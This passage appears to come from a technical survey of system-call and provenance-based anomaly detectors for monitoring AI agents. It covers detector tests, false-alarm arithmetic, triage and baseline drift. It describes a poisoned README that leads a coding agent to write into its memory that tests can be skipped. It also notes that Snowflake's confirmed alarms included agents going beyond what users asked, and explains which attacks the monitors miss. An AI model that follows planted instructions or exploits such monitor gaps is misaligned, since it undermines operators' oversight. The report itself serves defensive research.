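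The build-server experiments are closer to an agent's work because the server routinely downloaded and installed packages. In the first scenario, an attacker exploited a flaw in the download program `wget` to deliver a package containing a remote-control program. Once installed, that program connected to the attacker, who changed the server's build settings. The second scenario exploited a flaw in the Bash shell. Han and colleagues deliberately made the attacks similar to the clean runs. They trained on 100 clean graphs at a time and tested on 25 clean and 25 attack graphs.

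Han and colleagues report that UNICORN caught 96 percent of attacks in the first scenario and 80 percent in the second, and that 85 and 75 percent of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of clean and attack graphs, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 17 and 27 percent. They call this a small number of false alarms, but it would probably be too many for an operator who starts hundreds of runs a day. Encouragingly, UNICORN detected half of the attacks in the first scenario as soon as the package arrived.

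UNICORN's nearly perfect results on recordings from a security exercise run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, are less convincing. In the FreeBSD recordings, the average attack graph had 386,548 nodes, against 59,983 for the average clean graph, so UNICORN may partly have detected differences in how the two kinds of recording were made. The Linux recordings contained only two clean graphs, too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

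Agent runs may also be too short for UNICORN's usual settings. On the build server, UNICORN made a sketch after every 3,000 new edges. The average session that King and colleagues recorded contained about 3,500 events, which would give roughly one sketch per run and no useful order of clusters. Making sketches more often may not work, because UNICORN detected none of the attacks in the first build-server scenario when it made one every 500 edges.

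An alarm from UNICORN also applies to the whole graph, so it doesn't identify the process or file responsible. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is hard to work out from the model. They also expect more difficulty on workstations, where people do many kinds of work, than on servers with well-defined tasks. A general-purpose agent resembles a workstation in this respect.

### Judging individual events and programs

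Later systems produce narrower alarms. ANCHOR's detector is a neural network that learns to predict the type of each interaction, such as a read or a program start, from the entities involved and their history. A poor prediction suggests unusual behavior. Zheng and colleagues found that clean program starts can be harder to predict than clean reads, so ANCHOR gives each type its own threshold, equal to the mean prediction error plus k standard deviations. The write score uses separate averages for the same reason.

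ANCHOR calculates the mean and standard deviation from the same 15-minute window it checks for anomalies, which could be a problem for short runs. In a set of five values, none can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. If k were 2 and a window contained five program starts, even a very strange one could not cross the threshold.

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) instead learns how each named program usually behaves. It turns every process in the clean graphs into a list of numbers based on the process's actions, their timing and its neighbors. A neural network places processes with the same name close together. Each name then has a center and a radius that covers most of its clean examples. ProvAgent raises an alarm if a new process falls outside its name's radius or lies closer to another name's center. It also builds profiles for files and network ports.

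This can expose an attacker who copies `curl` and calls it `pytest`, which a check against known program names would miss. The alarm is also easier to interpret because it shows which program the process resembles. However, programs that make similar system calls cause false alarms. Yan and colleagues give the example of `mv`, which moves files, and `sleep`, which only waits. Python would also be a poor fit because its behavior depends entirely on the script, so its clean examples would be widely scattered.

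Individual malicious nodes are still difficult to find. On a set of Linux recordings from the DARPA exercise, ProvAgent's detector flagged 71 of 118 attack-related nodes and 6,574 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms were correct. Of two earlier systems, MAGIC flagged 115 of the attack nodes but also 394,906 harmless ones, while Kairos flagged no harmless nodes but only 4 attack nodes. Yan and colleagues don't expect a person to read all of ProvAgent's alarms, so they pass them to a group of language-model agents for investigation.

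### Counting calls with an autoencoder

All these methods need detailed records. Counting how often a process makes each call, and ignoring everything else, adds much less overhead. *Process Behaviour Anomaly Detection Using eBPF and Unsupervised-Learning Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this with a program that keeps 512 counters in the kernel, one for each possible call number. The monitor reads the counters every 100 milliseconds. Because the kernel doesn't send a separate event for each call, there is no event buffer to overflow.

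An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. This one compresses 512 values to 256 and expands them again. Since it trains only on normal activity, it should reproduce unusual activity badly. The monitor adds up the errors and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the highest total from a set of clean test samples.

The demonstration used the Spotify music player. The training data covered streaming music and browsing playlists, but not clicking the button that connects an account to Facebook. Clicking it produced an error of 30.6, against a threshold of 10. The demonstration provided only this one successful example and did not measure false alarms. The threshold came from only 106 clean samples. If future clean samples were similar and independent, about one in 107 would have a higher error than any of those 106, or one roughly every 11 seconds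 at ten samples a second.

The program's measure of call rates is also questionable. It is 1 minus the ratio of a call's previous count to its current count. Ten more `read` calls give 0.5 if the process has already made ten, but about 0.001 if it has made 10,000. The measure therefore becomes less sensitive as the process runs. Subtracting the old count from the new one would avoid this. A call's first use always gives 1, and the three calls that contributed most to the Spotify alarm had errors close to 1, so a plain list of known calls might have raised the same alarm.

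Better rate measurements could still help detect an agent that suddenly reads thousands of files or opens connections in a loop. But they can't show which files or destinations are involved, so the theft of one credentials file would look like any other small read and send. The published program also counts calls from only one process, so it would miss every command an agent runs in a child process unless the designer changed it to count calls for the whole container.

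## Testing detectors on four agent workloads

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues ran nine detectors, including STIDE, UNICORN and the write score, on recordings of the same AI agent. This let them compare methods that researchers had mostly tested on different programs and attacks. Two of the detectors differ only in whether they use one pooled baseline or a separate baseline for each workload, so comparing them shows the effect of separate baselines.

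### The attacks and the clean runs

All the attacks targeted the agent's self-state. Suppose a poisoned README leads a coding agent to write in its memory file, while fixing `parser.py`, that the project's tests are unreliable and can be skipped. The agent rereads this file in later sessions, so one write can affect many future tasks. The false claim influences the model's reasoning without producing any system call of its own. The monitor can therefore detect the attack only when the agent changes the file, unless the agent later does something visibly odd.

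The team made 55 attack runs, 35 through the language model and 20 by carrying out the operation directly. Attacks through the model are more realistic because the recording includes the reading, model traffic and commands that lead up to the change. Direct attacks can cover operations that a model might refuse or get wrong, but they may leave traces that a real attack would not, such as an unfamiliar process. A detector that examines the whole run could react to those traces instead of the attack.

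The team trained the detectors on the 176 clean runs already described, which came from all four workloads. It held back another 60 clean runs to count false alarms. These came from 20 scenarios, five per workload, each run three times.

### What each detector receives

| Detector | What it receives | When it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | file contents (as hashes) and attributes, compared with an earlier snapshot | a monitored file has changed |
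| Falco | system calls with their arguments | an event matches a rule |
| STIDE | the order of call names in the agent's core processes | sequences of six calls are missing from the workload's clean runs |
| UNICORN | a provenance graph that includes each node's role | the graph doesn't fit the patterns in the workload's clean runs |
| Pooled write score | size and timing of each write to self-state | a write is at least 2 standard deviations from the average of all clean runs |
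| Per-workload write score | the same | a write is at least 2 standard deviations from the average of that workload's clean runs |

AIDE, the Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment, is a long-established file-integrity checker. It needs only a snapshot of the files in a trusted state, and Falco needs its rules, so neither has to learn from clean runs.

The other three detectors are classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. CART (classification and regression trees) learns a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a write added more than a certain number of bytes. FIGS (fast interpretable greedy-tree sums) adds up the results of several small trees. All three learn from labelled attacks as well as clean examples, so their scores depend partly on how closely the test attacks resemble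 those in training. They could classify 23 of the 55 attack runs, the same number as the write scores, which suggests that they also depended on writes.

### The results

The table shows how many runs each detector flagged, out of those it could decide on. Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, summarizes each detector's performance. A detector that raises alarms at random scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The last column recalculates the index over all 55 attack runs and all 60 clean runs, counting "no decision" as "no alarm".

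| Detector | Attack runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference in rates, decided runs (points) | Difference in rates, all runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 41 | 41 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 (78%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 43 | 43 |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 3 | 3 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 (85%) | 35 of 47 (74%) | 11 | 5 |
| Pooled write score | 19 of 23 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 66 | 18 |
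| Per-workload write score | 20 of 23 (87%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 75 | 25 |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 (65%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 54 | 16 |
| CART | 15 of 23 (65%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 60 | 22 |
| FIGS | 13 of 23 (57%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 52 | 19 |

The per-workload write score is clearly the best detector on the runs it could decide, but it caught only 36 percent of all 55 attacks, fewer than Falco and AIDE. The write scores had nothing to measure in 32 attack runs, and an attacker can choose an operation they don't cover. Anyone relying on a single detector should therefore use the last column. The other column is more useful to an operator who already has separate protection against deletions and permission changes.

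Neither column is enough to choose a detector, because the difference weights missed attacks and false alarms equally. Falco ranks first in the last column, but it flagged about one in three clean runs, which makes a lot of work for whoever reads the alarms. Other monitors have also raised many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an evaluation of formal monitors, which check recorded agent actions against written properties. They caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of benign runs.

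STIDE flagged all 55 attacks, but this is no evidence that it recognized them, because a detector that flagged every run would have caught the same 55 with only two more false alarms. The result is close to what the earlier arithmetic predicts for long runs, which almost inevitably contain a few unseen sequences. A stricter threshold might have helped. UNICORN has a milder version of the same problem. It flagged 70 of the 88 runs on which it could decide, with only a modest difference between attack runs and clean ones.

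CART looks like a good choice if false alarms are a serious problem. It flagged four fewer clean runs than the per-workload write score, but also five fewer attacks. Both differences are small, and CART had the advantage of training on labelled attacks. The write score needed none, so it may be better at detecting attacks that nobody has described.

### Where the false alarms fell

Of the 60 clean test runs, 32 changed the agent's self-state. AIDE flagged 32 runs, as we would expect from a tool that reports every change. It can detect that the memory file changed, but not whether the user asked for the change.

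All the false alarms from the two write scores also came from those 32 runs. The pooled score flagged 10 of them, or 31 percent, and the per-workload score flagged 7, or 22 percent. Both rates are much higher than the 17 and 12 percent in the table, which include 28 runs with no change to score.

The overall rate therefore depends on how often an agent changes its own files. If a share q of clean runs changes self-state and the detector flags 22 percent of those, its false-positive rate is

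0.22 × q.

In the coding workload, about 15 percent of clean runs changed a self-state file, which would give a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. In an operations workload where every run changes one, the rate would be 22 percent. These estimates assume that a change is equally likely to raise a false alarm in every workload, which is probably wrong, but they show why a single rate for all agents can be misleading.

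STIDE flagged all 32 runs that changed self-state and 26 of the 28 that did not, so changes to self-state can't explain 26 of its 58 false alarms. Variation elsewhere in the agent's work triggered those 26, and an operator who checked the memory and configuration files after one of them would find no changes.

The same breakdown suggests choosing a detector by workload, which is simpler than fitting a statistical baseline to each one. An integrity checker is a poor detector for an operations agent, which is supposed to edit its settings. For a coding agent, it would raise false alarms on only about 15 percent of clean runs. If AIDE catches 95 percent of attacks there, as it did across the whole test, its detection rate would be about 80 points higher than its false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues' table doesn't report this difference, which combines a detection rate from all workloads with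 file counts from one. Still, an operator could reasonably try alerting on any file change for coding agents before training a detector.

### What separate baselines changed

Only the two write scores show the effect of conditioning on the workload, because they use the same measurements, formula and threshold. STIDE and UNICORN also had a separate baseline for each workload, but the team ran no pooled version of either, so we can't tell whether separate baselines contributed to their high false-positive rates or helped them catch attacks.

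The per-workload score performed very slightly better than the pooled score. It raised three fewer false alarms in 60 runs, a reduction of 5 percentage points, and caught one more of the 23 attacks.

Chen and colleagues estimate a false-positive rate of 5 to 31.7 percent for the pooled score and 0 to 26.7 percent for the per-workload score. The ranges are wide because the team resampled whole scenarios, keeping each scenario's three runs together. A standard formula that treats the 60 runs as independent gives about 6 to 22 percent for the per-workload score, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

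Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially since both scores judged the same runs. It is better to look only at the runs on which they disagreed. The best case for separate baselines is that they removed three false alarms and added none. If both methods were equally good and the three runs were independent, all three disagreements would go the same way with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4.

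Even the best case is weak evidence. If the three runs repeated one scenario, they would count for little more than a single observation.

In another version of the evaluation, which used simulated attacks, Chen and colleagues found that separate baselines produced larger increases in both detections and false alarms. They recorded harmless file events from an agent based on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They then inserted 43 artificial attacks into these recordings, one at a time, and repeated this with 30 random divisions into training and test data. Averaged over the attack types and the four workloads, separate baselines raised the true-positive rate by about 21 percentage points, but they also flagged many more harmless writes.

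| Workload | Average number of clean events in training | Harmless events flagged, pooled baseline | Harmless events flagged, per-workload baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17 | 0% | 36% |
| Knowledge work | 17 | 14% | 33% |
| Operations | 761 | 8% | 8% |
| General assistance | 43 | 0% | 18% |

The average across workloads rises from about 6 to 24 percent, which cancels most of the gain in detection. It rises because splitting leaves some baselines with too little data, though the operations baseline, with 761 events, had enough.

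Chen and colleagues consider the pooled baseline's low false-positive rates misleading because operations data dominated the average and made the detector too tolerant on the other workloads. That tolerance explains the missed attacks, but the detector was still right not to flag harmless writes, and operators benefit from fewer false alarms whatever the cause. A fairer comparison would lower the pooled threshold until both versions flagged the same share of harmless writes, then count the attacks each caught.

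In the simulation, separate baselines improved detection of some attacks and reduced it for others. The pooled baseline often missed small edits to the configuration file because the operations agent had made varied edits to the same file. The coding baseline, which contained no such edits, caught every one of these attacks. For large writes to memory, the pooled baseline caught at least 80 percent in every workload, while the operations baseline caught only about 67 to 77 percent because such writes were common in the operations agent's clean runs. Separate baselines therefore limit the detector's tolerance for a change to the workloads where similar changes normally occur.

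The simulation seems to contradict the test on 60 clean runs, where separate baselines reduced false alarms, partly because the two used different units. The simulation counted alarms per event, and the test counted them per run. Most coding runs contain no self-state event. About two in fifteen would include a self-state change, so even a 36 percent false-positive rate per event would add only about one false alarm to the total.

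In the simulation, each agent performed the same 30 tasks in five different orders, so repeats of a task could appear in both training and test data. This should make harmless writes in the test data look more familiar than they would in new work, yet the coding baseline still flagged over a third of them. The test on 60 runs avoided this problem by using new scenarios, and its attacks were real operations on a running system. It gives the better estimate of the benefit, but it is too small to establish whether the benefit exists or how large it is.

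### How far the results carry

The experiment used one agent implementation. Another agent might save its memory in a database instead of text files, or rewrite the whole file whenever one line changes. Either would change the distribution of write sizes and every result that depends on it. All the attacks targeted self-state, so the table contains no evidence about credential theft or a backdoor in the project's own code.

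The workloads differ partly because the team designed them to. In the simulation, the team instructed the coding agent not to write to its main memory file during normal tasks, and told the knowledge-work agent that memory notes were its main output. These are plausible ways to set up an agent, but they make the workloads easier to separate. Two teams using the same general-purpose assistant for coding and research might produce much more similar records, which would make separate baselines less useful.

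Five test scenarios per workload are also too few to judge any one workload. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in the five coding scenarios. If p is the true chance of a false alarm in a new scenario, the chance of seeing none in five is (1 − p)⁵, which doesn't fall to 5 percent until p reaches about 45 percent. A detector with a perfect result on five scenarios could therefore still raise false alarms on nearly half of all tasks. Running each scenario three times helps a little, but far less than adding ten new scenarios.

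The experiment is still informative, because STIDE's failure on clean runs and the gap in the write scores' coverage are both too large to result from an unlucky choice of scenarios. The ranking of the write scores against the three classifiers is much less certain.

### A checklist for judging a detector test

Most published tests of agent monitors will have some of these weaknesses. The following questions should help a reader decide how much weight to give a particular test.

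1. Did the detector face new tasks, or had it trained on other runs of the same ones?

2. Do the clean runs include close look-alikes? *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) has a good example, although its aim is to find unauthorized AI agents on company computers, not attacks. Its tests include "behavioural twins", which run the same scripts as the agents, with the same processes, connections and timing, but contact an ordinary web service instead of a language model. A detector that flags the twins has learned what scripts look like, not what agents look like.

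3. Did the testers look for the detector's known weaknesses? The same tests include a harmless `git` loop that inherits a setting normally associated with language models, because the designers suspected that it would fool their detector. A random sample of clean runs could easily have missed this case.

4. Could the laboratory itself have given the attacks away? *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of security testing, notes that researchers have found artefacts in simulated data that could bias any measure of detection. Test equipment can also interfere directly. An AI coding agent ran the *Detecting Shadow AI* experiments, and in a first run the detector attributed a tool server from one of the tests to that agent.

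5. How did the testers produce the attacks? Results for attacks through the model and attacks carried out directly should appear separately, since a detector may do well on only one kind.

6. Does the detection rate include every attack? A result such as 20 of 23 needs the total number of attacks beside it, here 55. The report should also give the number of clean runs on which the detector made no decision.

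7. What does one false alarm refer to? A rate per write, per process or per run can describe the same detector with very different numbers. The report should also separate clean runs that contain the monitored activity from those that don't.

8. Is there a comparison that changes only one thing? A claim about separate baselines needs a pooled version of the same detector, with the same inputs and test runs. The two versions should also have the same false-positive rate, or the report should show results across a range of thresholds.

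9. Did the testers choose the threshold before they scored the test runs? If they tried several and reported the best one, the detector will probably do worse on new data.

10. How many independent tasks support the result? When two detectors differ by only a few runs, the report should say which runs those were and whether they came from the same task.

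## Setting the alarm threshold and handling false alarms

When Chen and colleagues tested the per-workload write score on the runs it could classify, about three in four alarms were real. Attacks made up more than a quarter of those runs. They would be rarer in daily use, so a far smaller proportion of alarms would be real.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how the rarity of attacks affects a detector's alarms. If p is the share of runs that contain an attack, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

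p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Suppose an operator starts 10,000 agent runs a day, and 10 of them contain an attack. At its measured detection rate of 87 percent and false-positive rate of 11.7 percent, the write score would raise about 9 true alarms and 1,170 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Catching every attack would add only about one true alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about 9 a day, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.09 percent, less than a hundredth of the measured one.

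Even this is optimistic, because the 87 percent figure excludes attacks that involve no write. The score caught 36 percent of all 55 attack runs. At that rate, 10 attacks a day would produce about 4 true alarms, and the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent. The number of attacks is also a guess. With 100 a day, about 7 percent of the alarms would be real at the measured rates.

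Axelsson's example was a small Unix installation that produced a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so he divided the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 events, two thirds of the alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of alarms would be real.

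A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gave a fuller version of the argument and compared this requirement with published tests. Two statistical anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A hidden Markov model of system calls came close to meeting the requirement, but it was tested on individual Unix programs, whose behavior is much steadier than an agent's.

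He found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms people tolerate, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A false-positive rate of 0.09 percent may therefore still be too high for people to take the alarms seriously.

### How many clean runs it takes to prove a low rate

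If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no alarm in n independent clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no alarms, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs with no alarms. The table applies this to the example above, with 87 percent detection and 10 attacks in 10,000 runs.

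| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Clean runs without an alarm needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 1,169 | 0.7% | 25 |
| 1% | 100 | 8% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 30,000 |

A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test for 0.1 percent would then need about 4,700 runs.

The runs also have to be independent. The 60 clean test runs that Chen and colleagues used came from 20 scenarios. Even if a detector had flagged none of them, the bound would be about 5 percent with the runs treated as independent, and about 14 percent if repeats of a scenario always give the same result. In a larger test, finding 3,000 different tasks and making sure that none of the runs contains an attack would be much harder than getting the machine time. At the 15 seconds that King and colleagues' sessions took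 on average, 3,000 runs would take about 12 hours one after another.

An operator can find an upper limit on false alarms by letting the detector score ordinary runs for a while without alerting anyone. If it would have raised 12 alarms in 10,000 runs, at most 12 of those alarms were false, however many attacks there were. The count also shows how many alarms people would have to review, and nobody has to label the runs first. It doesn't show how many attacks the detector would miss.

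### Why good test results disappoint in operation

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators used so few of the many machine-learning detectors that researchers had published for network intrusions. Part of their answer was the harm that errors do. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. They also argued that machine learning is better at finding more examples of something familiar than at recognizing something new as harmful. Normal network traffic varies more than researchers tend to expect, and good data for testing is scarce.

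Sommer and Paxson's remaining objection is that an anomaly detector reports unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. If the alarm says that a write to the memory file scored 2.3, the operator still has to do almost all the work of finding out. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task and understanding why its features should separate attacks from normal activity. Dividing runs by workload follows the first recommendation, but it doesn't make alarms easier to interpret.

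### Starting from an alarm budget

It makes sense to start from the number of alarms people can review. If a reviewer can check 20 alarms a day at 15 minutes each, and the agent completes 10,000 runs a day, then at most 0.2 percent of runs can raise an alarm. The threshold should then be a score that about 99.8 percent of clean runs stay below.

A small collection of clean runs isn't enough to set that threshold. Suppose the operator has 60 independent clean runs and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The next clean run has a 1 in 61 chance of scoring higher, which would cause about 160 false alarms a day.

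The operator can instead assume a shape for the distribution and extrapolate a threshold from it. If clean measurements followed a normal curve, only about 0.006 percent would lie 4 or more standard deviations from the mean. If we know nothing about the shape, we can guarantee only that the share is at most 6.25 percent. The true share could be anywhere between these figures, so the operator has to check an extrapolated threshold on many more runs.

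Raising the threshold also makes a detector miss more attacks. Chen and colleagues fixed one threshold for each detector before the test, which keeps the comparison fair but doesn't show how many attacks the write score would still catch at a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent. Axelsson's discussion of randomized detectors gives a baseline. An operator could cut the false alarm rate from 11.7 to 0.2 percent by keeping one alarm in 58 at random, but detection would fall to 1.5 percent and the share of alarms that are real would not change. A higher threshold is worthwhile only if it catches more attacks than random selection would at the same false alarm rate, which requires attacks to score higher than the clean runs that cause false alarms.

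### Dividing the budget between workloads

A single threshold can let one workload use up most of the budget. By the earlier estimates, the write score would flag about 3 percent of clean coding runs and 22 percent of clean operations runs. If 8,000 of the 10,000 daily runs are coding and 2,000 are operations, coding would produce 240 false alarms and operations 440, so reviewers would spend most of their time on operations runs, which are a fifth of the total.

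With separate thresholds, the operator could allow ten alarms a day for each workload, or 0.125 percent of coding runs and 0.5 percent of operations runs. An equal split may not be best, because each additional alarm should go to the workload where it is likely to prevent the most harm. That may be operations if those agents can change production servers. But each threshold needs its own evidence, so supporting a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent in both workloads would take about 3,000 clean runs from each.

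### One alarm per event or per run

Even at Axelsson's target of one false alarm per 100,000 events, about 0.35 percent of clean agent runs would raise an alarm, because a run of 3,500 system calls contains 350 events of ten records each. With 10,000 runs a day, that is about 35 false alarms, more than the reviewer in the example could check.

Scoring events as they happen is still useful, because waiting for the end of the run gives an attack time to finish. The monitor can then combine all the suspicious events from a run into one alarm for the reviewer.

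Alarms from several runs may also share a cause. If a compiler upgrade makes 300 coding runs start the same unfamiliar program, a reviewer should get one case with all 300 runs attached. The monitor can group alarms by the new program, file or destination. The reviewer should then check whether any run in the group did anything else unusual, because an attack that happened to use the new compiler would otherwise be missed among the harmless runs.

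### Log, slow, hold or stop

At the rates in the first example, there are about 134 false alarms for every true one. Interrupting a run after each alarm is therefore worthwhile only if letting an attack continue does more than 134 times as much harm as an unnecessary interruption. A ten-second pause before an agent sends data to a new address may well meet this condition, since stolen credentials can do a lot of damage. Cancelling a build that has run for two hours is harder to justify. A pause that lasts until a person approves the run would require more than a thousand approvals a day.

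Slowing a process down, as the pH monitor did, is a compromise between logging the anomaly and stopping the process. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) reports that users had to intervene because of pH's false alarms as rarely as once every five days. But pH monitored conventional programs, so an agent service with 10,000 runs a day would probably need far more attention.

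The response should also depend on whether someone can undo the action. Nobody can recall data that has left the machine, so the monitor would have to hold the connection before the data goes out. A change to the agent's memory file is easier to reverse. In one recovery test, Chen and colleagues used backups that the agent couldn't reach to restore files after all eight attacks. Backups under the agent's own account failed when the attack destroyed them too.

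Restoring files after a false alarm removes any legitimate changes made since the backup. Coding runs rarely change these files, so an operator could restore them fairly freely after an alarm. For operations agents, the operator should review the changes first.

### A cheap first pass and a costlier review

Most of the allowed alarms are for harmless runs that a closer look would clear. In two-stage triage, a lightweight detector picks out unusual runs, and a slower, more informed review selects the ones a person should examine.

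Google's Agent Anomaly Detection checks an agent's activity in layers, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. A statistical pass covers all of the agent's traffic, and a language model then reads the sessions that stand out. If a case needs more detail, a third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the listing tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical pass flags the number of repeated calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping and recommends limits on the tool.

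Google's system analyzes sessions outside the live path, so it doesn't delay the agent. An application can use its findings to block later tool calls or halt a later turn, but the call that caused the alarm may already have succeeded. The system is in private preview, and the article gives no error rates. The article's example finding has a probability of 95 percent, but an operator shouldn't rely on that figure until reviewers have checked whether about 95 in 100 findings with that probability are real.

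By the earlier arithmetic, using the write score as the first stage would send the second-stage review about 9 attacks and 1,170 harmless runs a day, instead of all 10,000 runs. If the review recognizes 90 percent of those attacks, it must wrongly confirm no more than about 1 in 150 of the harmless runs for half of the final alarms to be real. These harmless runs are the ones that look most like attacks, so the review's error rate on ordinary runs doesn't show whether it can meet that limit. Attacks that the first stage misses never reach the review, which is a reason to set the first threshold low.

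### Giving the reviewer a description of normal

A language model that has general information about attacks but none about the monitored machine can create false alarms of its own. Zheng and colleagues, who built the ANCHOR system, found examples in the published reports of an earlier system, OCR-APT. Its language model had interpreted `vmstat` and `lsof`, two ordinary monitoring commands, as signs of reconnaissance, and a routine package backup as an attempt to gain privileges and stay on the machine.

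ANCHOR therefore gives its language model a description of how processes and files normally behave in that deployment, along with knowledge of high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and found that these local baselines contributed most to the quality of its attack reports. ANCHOR also uses earlier findings when investigating later activity, but only high-confidence ones, because an early mistake could distort everything that follows. Processing a full day of audit records costs on the order of dollars.

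The language-model agents that investigate ProvAgent's alarms also compare them with profiles of harmless behavior. Yan and colleagues report a minimum cost of $0.06 a day. They argue that because attacks are so rare, human analysts spend long periods dismissing false alarms and become less vigilant, the effect that worried Axelsson. Language models don't have this problem, but they can still classify an alarm incorrectly.

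In *HIDBench*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models logs from computers under attack. On the older of two DARPA collections, an average of 89 percent of what each model flagged was malicious. On the newer, noisier collection, this fell to 61 percent, and the average false-positive rate rose from 0.008 to 0.128 percent. Newer models may do better. Sun and colleagues built every log extract around a known attack, so the test doesn't show how often a model would falsely report an attack in a completely clean run. That rate matters in triage, where more than 99 percent of the runs that reach the model could be clean.

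### What reviewers found in 610 flagged sessions

The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions of internal activity that its agent monitor had flagged, and published one of the few counts of what such alarms turn out to be.

| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

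Even if every unresolved session turned out to be a real problem, only 8 percent of the alarms would have been correct. Most of the others came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake concludes that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context.

These figures come from Snowflake's detector, which reads messages, tool calls and their results in order, rather than system calls. It therefore receives the user's request as well as the agent's actions. It is mainly meant to catch people who direct an agent toward misuse, although the confirmed cases also included agents that went beyond what the user had asked. A detector that receives only system calls would have less information and might do worse.

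The count also can't give a true-positive or false-positive rate, because Snowflake reports no review of the sessions that the monitor didn't flag. The company warns against treating the findings as a measure of accuracy in production, but they show that the base-rate problem persists when a detector has much richer input than system calls.

Snowflake also mentions 98.2 percent accuracy for fast models it wants to use in the next version. Accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs were attacks, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 percent accurate.

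Its procedure for recording reviews is worth copying. Reviewers must give a reason for each decision, and later entries can't overwrite earlier ones. Over time, such records show which causes of false alarms recur and provide reviewed runs for the next baseline.

### When normal behavior changes

A threshold that meets the budget today may not meet it next month. Somayaji wrote that a networked computer "is a new system every day" because the internet around it keeps changing. An agent's system calls can also change when its provider updates the model, when someone adds a tool, or when a repository switches to another build program. Statisticians call this kind of change in data "drift."

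Suppose clean writes to a memory file add 40 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the detector flags any write outside 20 to 60 bytes. Then a new model writes longer notes that average 60 bytes. If the sizes follow a normal curve, about half of all clean writes now raise an alarm, up from fewer than 5 percent. Tests in which normal activity doesn't change can't reveal this weakness. Axelsson similarly suspected that false alarms stayed low in a DARPA evaluation because the testers introduced new attacks but no new background traffic.

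The daily number of alarms gives an early warning. If it normally averages 10 and the alarms are independent, more than 20 alarms should occur by chance on fewer than one day in 500. A sudden fall may mean that the recorder has stopped working, or that the agent now does less and the old baseline has become too lenient.

A rise in alarms doesn't show whether the cause is harmless. Drift usually affects many runs at about the same time as a known change, while an attack may affect only one run. But a poisoned README in a shared repository can also affect every run that reads it, and it would arrive with a repository update.

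A better test is to change one thing at a time. The operator can run the old and new versions of the agent on the same reviewed tasks, with the same files and tools. If the longer notes appear only with the new model, the model is the cause. If they appear only with the new copy of the repository, someone should read what changed in it. This test identifies the cause but doesn't prove that the cause is harmless. A tampered tool package would also produce new behavior whenever the agent used it, so a person still has to review what is new.

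### Retraining without learning the attacks

Once the operator has confirmed that a change is harmless, the baseline has to include it. Retraining every night on the latest runs would also train the detector on the attacks it missed. If there are 10 attacks a day and the detector catches 36 percent of them, about six attack runs enter the training data each day, even if reviewers remove every attack they confirm. Six runs in 10,000 would barely affect an average, but they could add an attacker's address to a set of known destinations. An attacker can also exploit automatic retraining.

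Leaving out every run that raised an alarm doesn't solve this, because the missed attacks raised none. It also makes the baseline too narrow. Suppose clean measurements follow a normal curve and the detector flags those at least 2 standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.6 percent of them. Removing these values shrinks the standard deviation to 0.88 times its original size. The retrained detector then flags about 7.9 percent of clean measurements, and about 10 percent after a second round of removal and retraining. Runs that reviewers have cleared as harmless need to go back into the training data.

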